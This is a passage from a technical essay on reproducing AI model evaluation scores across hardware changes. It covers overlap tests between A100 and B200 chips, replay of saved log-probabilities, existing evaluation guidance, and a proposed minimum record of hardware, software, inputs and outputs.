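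The laboratory can keep prompts identical across a replacement by saving the exact tokens the model receives after the software applies the template, and sending those same tokens to the new chip. A hash of each prompt is enough to show that two prompts differ, but the tokens are needed to find where.

Inputs can be identical in every run and still be wrong. *What Does a Harness Repair?* describes an earlier test in which the software gave the model each question's reference answer as if the model had already said it. Every request contained this fault, so repeating the test could not expose it, and an overlap test between two chips would have missed it too. The researchers found it by inspecting the inputs, checking the number of tokens in the prompts and comparing the results with trivial baselines.

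The same researchers later planned to log hashes of all their prompts before the main calls of another study. Logging the hashes beforehand lets a later reader check that nobody changed the prompts after seeing the results. Their software saved each list of hashes on the machine just before the calls that used it, but they did not commit the lists to the study's record in advance. An independent review pointed out this departure from the plan, and under their own rules they had to treat all the study's results as descriptive.

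### An overlap test in seven steps

An overlap test runs the same items on the old and new chips while both are available. The main difficulty is that the software that produced the old scores may not support the new chip. The laboratory then needs a version that runs on both, and must first measure, on the old chip, how switching to that version changes the scores.

1. Choose the test items and the equivalence margin before running anything on the new chip.
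2. Freeze the model weights, input tokens, scoring program and shared software version.
3. Run the test twice on the old chip with the shared version, grouping the requests differently, to measure ordinary noise.
4. Run the same items on the new chip with the same software and number format.
5. Switch to the software that the laboratory plans to use in future, and run the test again. Change the number format in a separate run.
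6. Use the paired test to compare each run with the one before it and with the original result.
7. Save the new results under their own label, next to the old baseline.

The table shows invented results for a test with 10,000 questions and a margin of two points.

| Run | Chip | Software | Format | Score | Change from previous run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A100 | old | BF16 | 80.0% | |
| 2 | A100 | shared | BF16 | 79.4% | −0.6 |
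| 3 | A100 | shared, requests regrouped | BF16 | 79.7% | +0.3 |
| 4 | B200 | shared | BF16 | 79.3% | −0.4 |
| 5 | B200 | new | BF16 | 78.8% | −0.5 |
| 6 | B200 | new | FP8 | 77.4% | −1.4 |

If 8% of the answers change between right and wrong in each comparison, the 90% interval extends about half a point on either side of the measured change. Each step then stays within the margin, but the total loss of 2.6 points does not. Run 5 is 1.2 points below the original, so the laboratory can continue its old series of scores on B200s in BF16. It should start a new series for FP8.

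The same drift can build up over several generations. If each replacement lowers the score by 1.2 points, each passes when compared only with the chip before it, but the total drop after three replacements is 3.6 points. The laboratory can notice this only if it keeps the first baseline.

The last step measures the combined effect of the coarser FP8 format and the way the B200 adds FP8 numbers. The steps do not separate these two causes because the old chip, the A100, has no FP8 matrix unit.

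*What Does a Harness Repair?* shows how to handle an unplanned replacement. The study plan named the rented machine, the chip and the driver, and allowed one change of chip and driver before the main calls. When no chip became free on that machine, the researchers copied its disks to another machine and logged the change. Their software then checked the chip and driver before each stage. To test repeatability, they later reran 12 sets of 400 items on the same chip, and all the outputs matched.

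### When the old chips are gone

A laboratory that has given up its A100s may be able to rent some. It should first run the arithmetic test vectors and a few hundred of the saved items on the rented machine. If the tokens match the old ones, the laboratory can use that machine in place of the original for the overlap test.

Saved answers make it possible to compare results across a chip replacement long after the original run. *What Does a Harness Repair?* compared a small model's answers with those from an earlier study on the same type of chip, and the right-or-wrong results matched on all 799 test items and all 399 items of a second set. For another model, the earlier answers came from a different type of chip, and the results matched on only 92.2% of the 799 items. The paper says a hardware effect would be consistent with this difference, but it did not test for one. It compared answer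 labels rather than tokens, so it could not show where the texts first diverged.

Without an old chip, the laboratory can also replay the saved text on a B200. It compares the new log-probabilities with the saved ones and counts the positions where the model would have produced a different token on the B200.

Pape and colleagues offer a rough standard for judging the differences. On the same H100, before the generated texts diverged, the top token's log-probability in most inference engines typically differed from the reference by less than 0.01 nats (root mean square). If the B200 differs from the saved values by much more than that, the laboratory should look for a fault or a change of format.

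Replay processes many tokens at once, which can require different kernels from those used to generate the text, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with the chip. The laboratory can estimate that part by generating new text on the B200 and replaying it there. Replay also cannot show whether a different token would have led to a wrong answer. To find out, the laboratory has to run the questions again on the B200, and it can then compare the results with the saved ones item by item. A saved repeat run from the A100 shows how much results vary without a change of chip.

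Software that imitates the old matrix unit can recompute a few disputed answers if the record includes the order of the additions. If only a total score remains, the laboratory can only compare the old and new totals as separate samples, which makes small changes hard to detect.

### What existing rules require

Current guidance covers software and settings better than chips. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out best practice for outside evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the European Union and nine countries. The paper recommends that evaluators keep full logs and "record the model version, provider, code commit hash, and all relevant protocol settings". It gives inference settings, prompt templates and scoring configurations as examples of settings, but the list does not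 mention the chip.

The Network also asks evaluators to document "the provider used and any known serving details". The chip could count as a serving detail, but evaluators who reach the model over the internet often don't know which chip it runs on. The Network also advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores, in case the provider is serving a degraded model. It suggests doing this with the exploratory set, which might have only two to five items. A set that small could reveal a collapse like that of Evo 2, but not a loss of five points.

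The Network builds on a draft by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST announced the draft in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until the end of March. The draft's voluntary practices cover choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The announcement lists reproducibility as one of the aims but does not mention hardware.

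According to the Network, Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". The Network's summary doesn't specify whether results must be reproducible on a different chip.

Entries to MLPerf, an industry benchmark for the speed of AI systems, describe the machine and its software. In the main category for inference, a speed result counts only if the model reaches a set share of a reference model's accuracy, typically 99% or 99.9%. This prevents a company from gaining speed by rounding the model's numbers very coarsely.

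This kind of accuracy target is less suitable for comparing an old chip with a new one. Suppose the reference model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly. A target of 99% of that accuracy allows a loss of 0.8 percentage points, or eight questions. If 76 answers switch between right and wrong by chance, an equivalent chip would miss the target in roughly one run in six. Two chips can also both meet the target and still differ on many individual answers.

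Laboratories' reports can leave out the hardware even when the score is a running time, as Anthropic's report on its training-code test does. A system card that uses such a test for a safety threshold should state the chip and the software. Pape and colleagues examined more than 35,000 research papers from leading machine-learning conferences and found that few named the inference engine.

### Cost, secrecy and a minimum record

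Most of these records cost little because software can log versions and hashes automatically, but repeated runs are expensive. The official run of FrontierMath Erdős cost about $20,000, so the five additional runs in the overlap table would cost about $100,000. For a test this expensive, an evaluator could run only the steps for the chip and the number format, or use a subset of the tasks and accept a wider margin.

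The need for secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing the full record. Driver and firmware versions can help an attacker, chip counts reveal a company's capacity, and published questions may end up in the training data of later models. A laboratory can keep the full record private and publish only hashes of the files. An auditor who later receives a file can check that it matches the published hash. *What Does a Harness Repair?* published hashes and withheld most question text, partly because of licence terms.

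A hash shows that a file is unchanged, but not when it was created. For three of their four studies, the researchers had only their own private record of the date. They registered the plan for the fourth with the Open Science Framework, an outside archive that recorded the time. A laboratory should deposit its hashes with an outside body before it replaces the chips, so it cannot rewrite the old baseline to fit the new results. Short entries need extra protection, because anyone could hash the names of all common chips and look for a match. Adding a long secret random number to the entry before hashing prevents this.

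The table lists a proposed minimum record for every evaluation and a proposed full record for results that may support a safety decision or a later audit. The full record includes everything in the minimum.

| Part of the record | Minimum | Full | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | exact chip model, number of chips, driver | firmware, device identities, replacement dates | linking a result to a chip and finding a matching one to rent |
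| Software | engine and library versions, code version | container, kernel settings, order of additions | rebuilding the test or imitating the old chip |
| Settings | number format, batch limit, temperature, seeds | batch size for every request | separating noise from a change of format |
| Inputs | hash of the exact tokens for each item | the tokens | detecting a changed prompt and finding the change |
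| Outputs | answer and result for each item | tokens, top five log-probabilities, a repeat run | paired comparison, first divergence and its margin |
| Arithmetic | one short test for each format used | saved inputs and output bits of larger multiplications | recognising the matrix unit and changes of kernel |
| Time and power | total time for each item | separate times for model and tools, labelled power readings | adjusting time limits and rebuilding power baselines |

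Customers of a hosted model can fill in the rows for inputs and outputs, but they depend on the provider for most of the others. If the provider won't name the chip, customers should enter "unknown" with the date and rerun a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals. A sudden change in the answers would show which older scores to check again, though it would not prove that the provider had replaced its chips.
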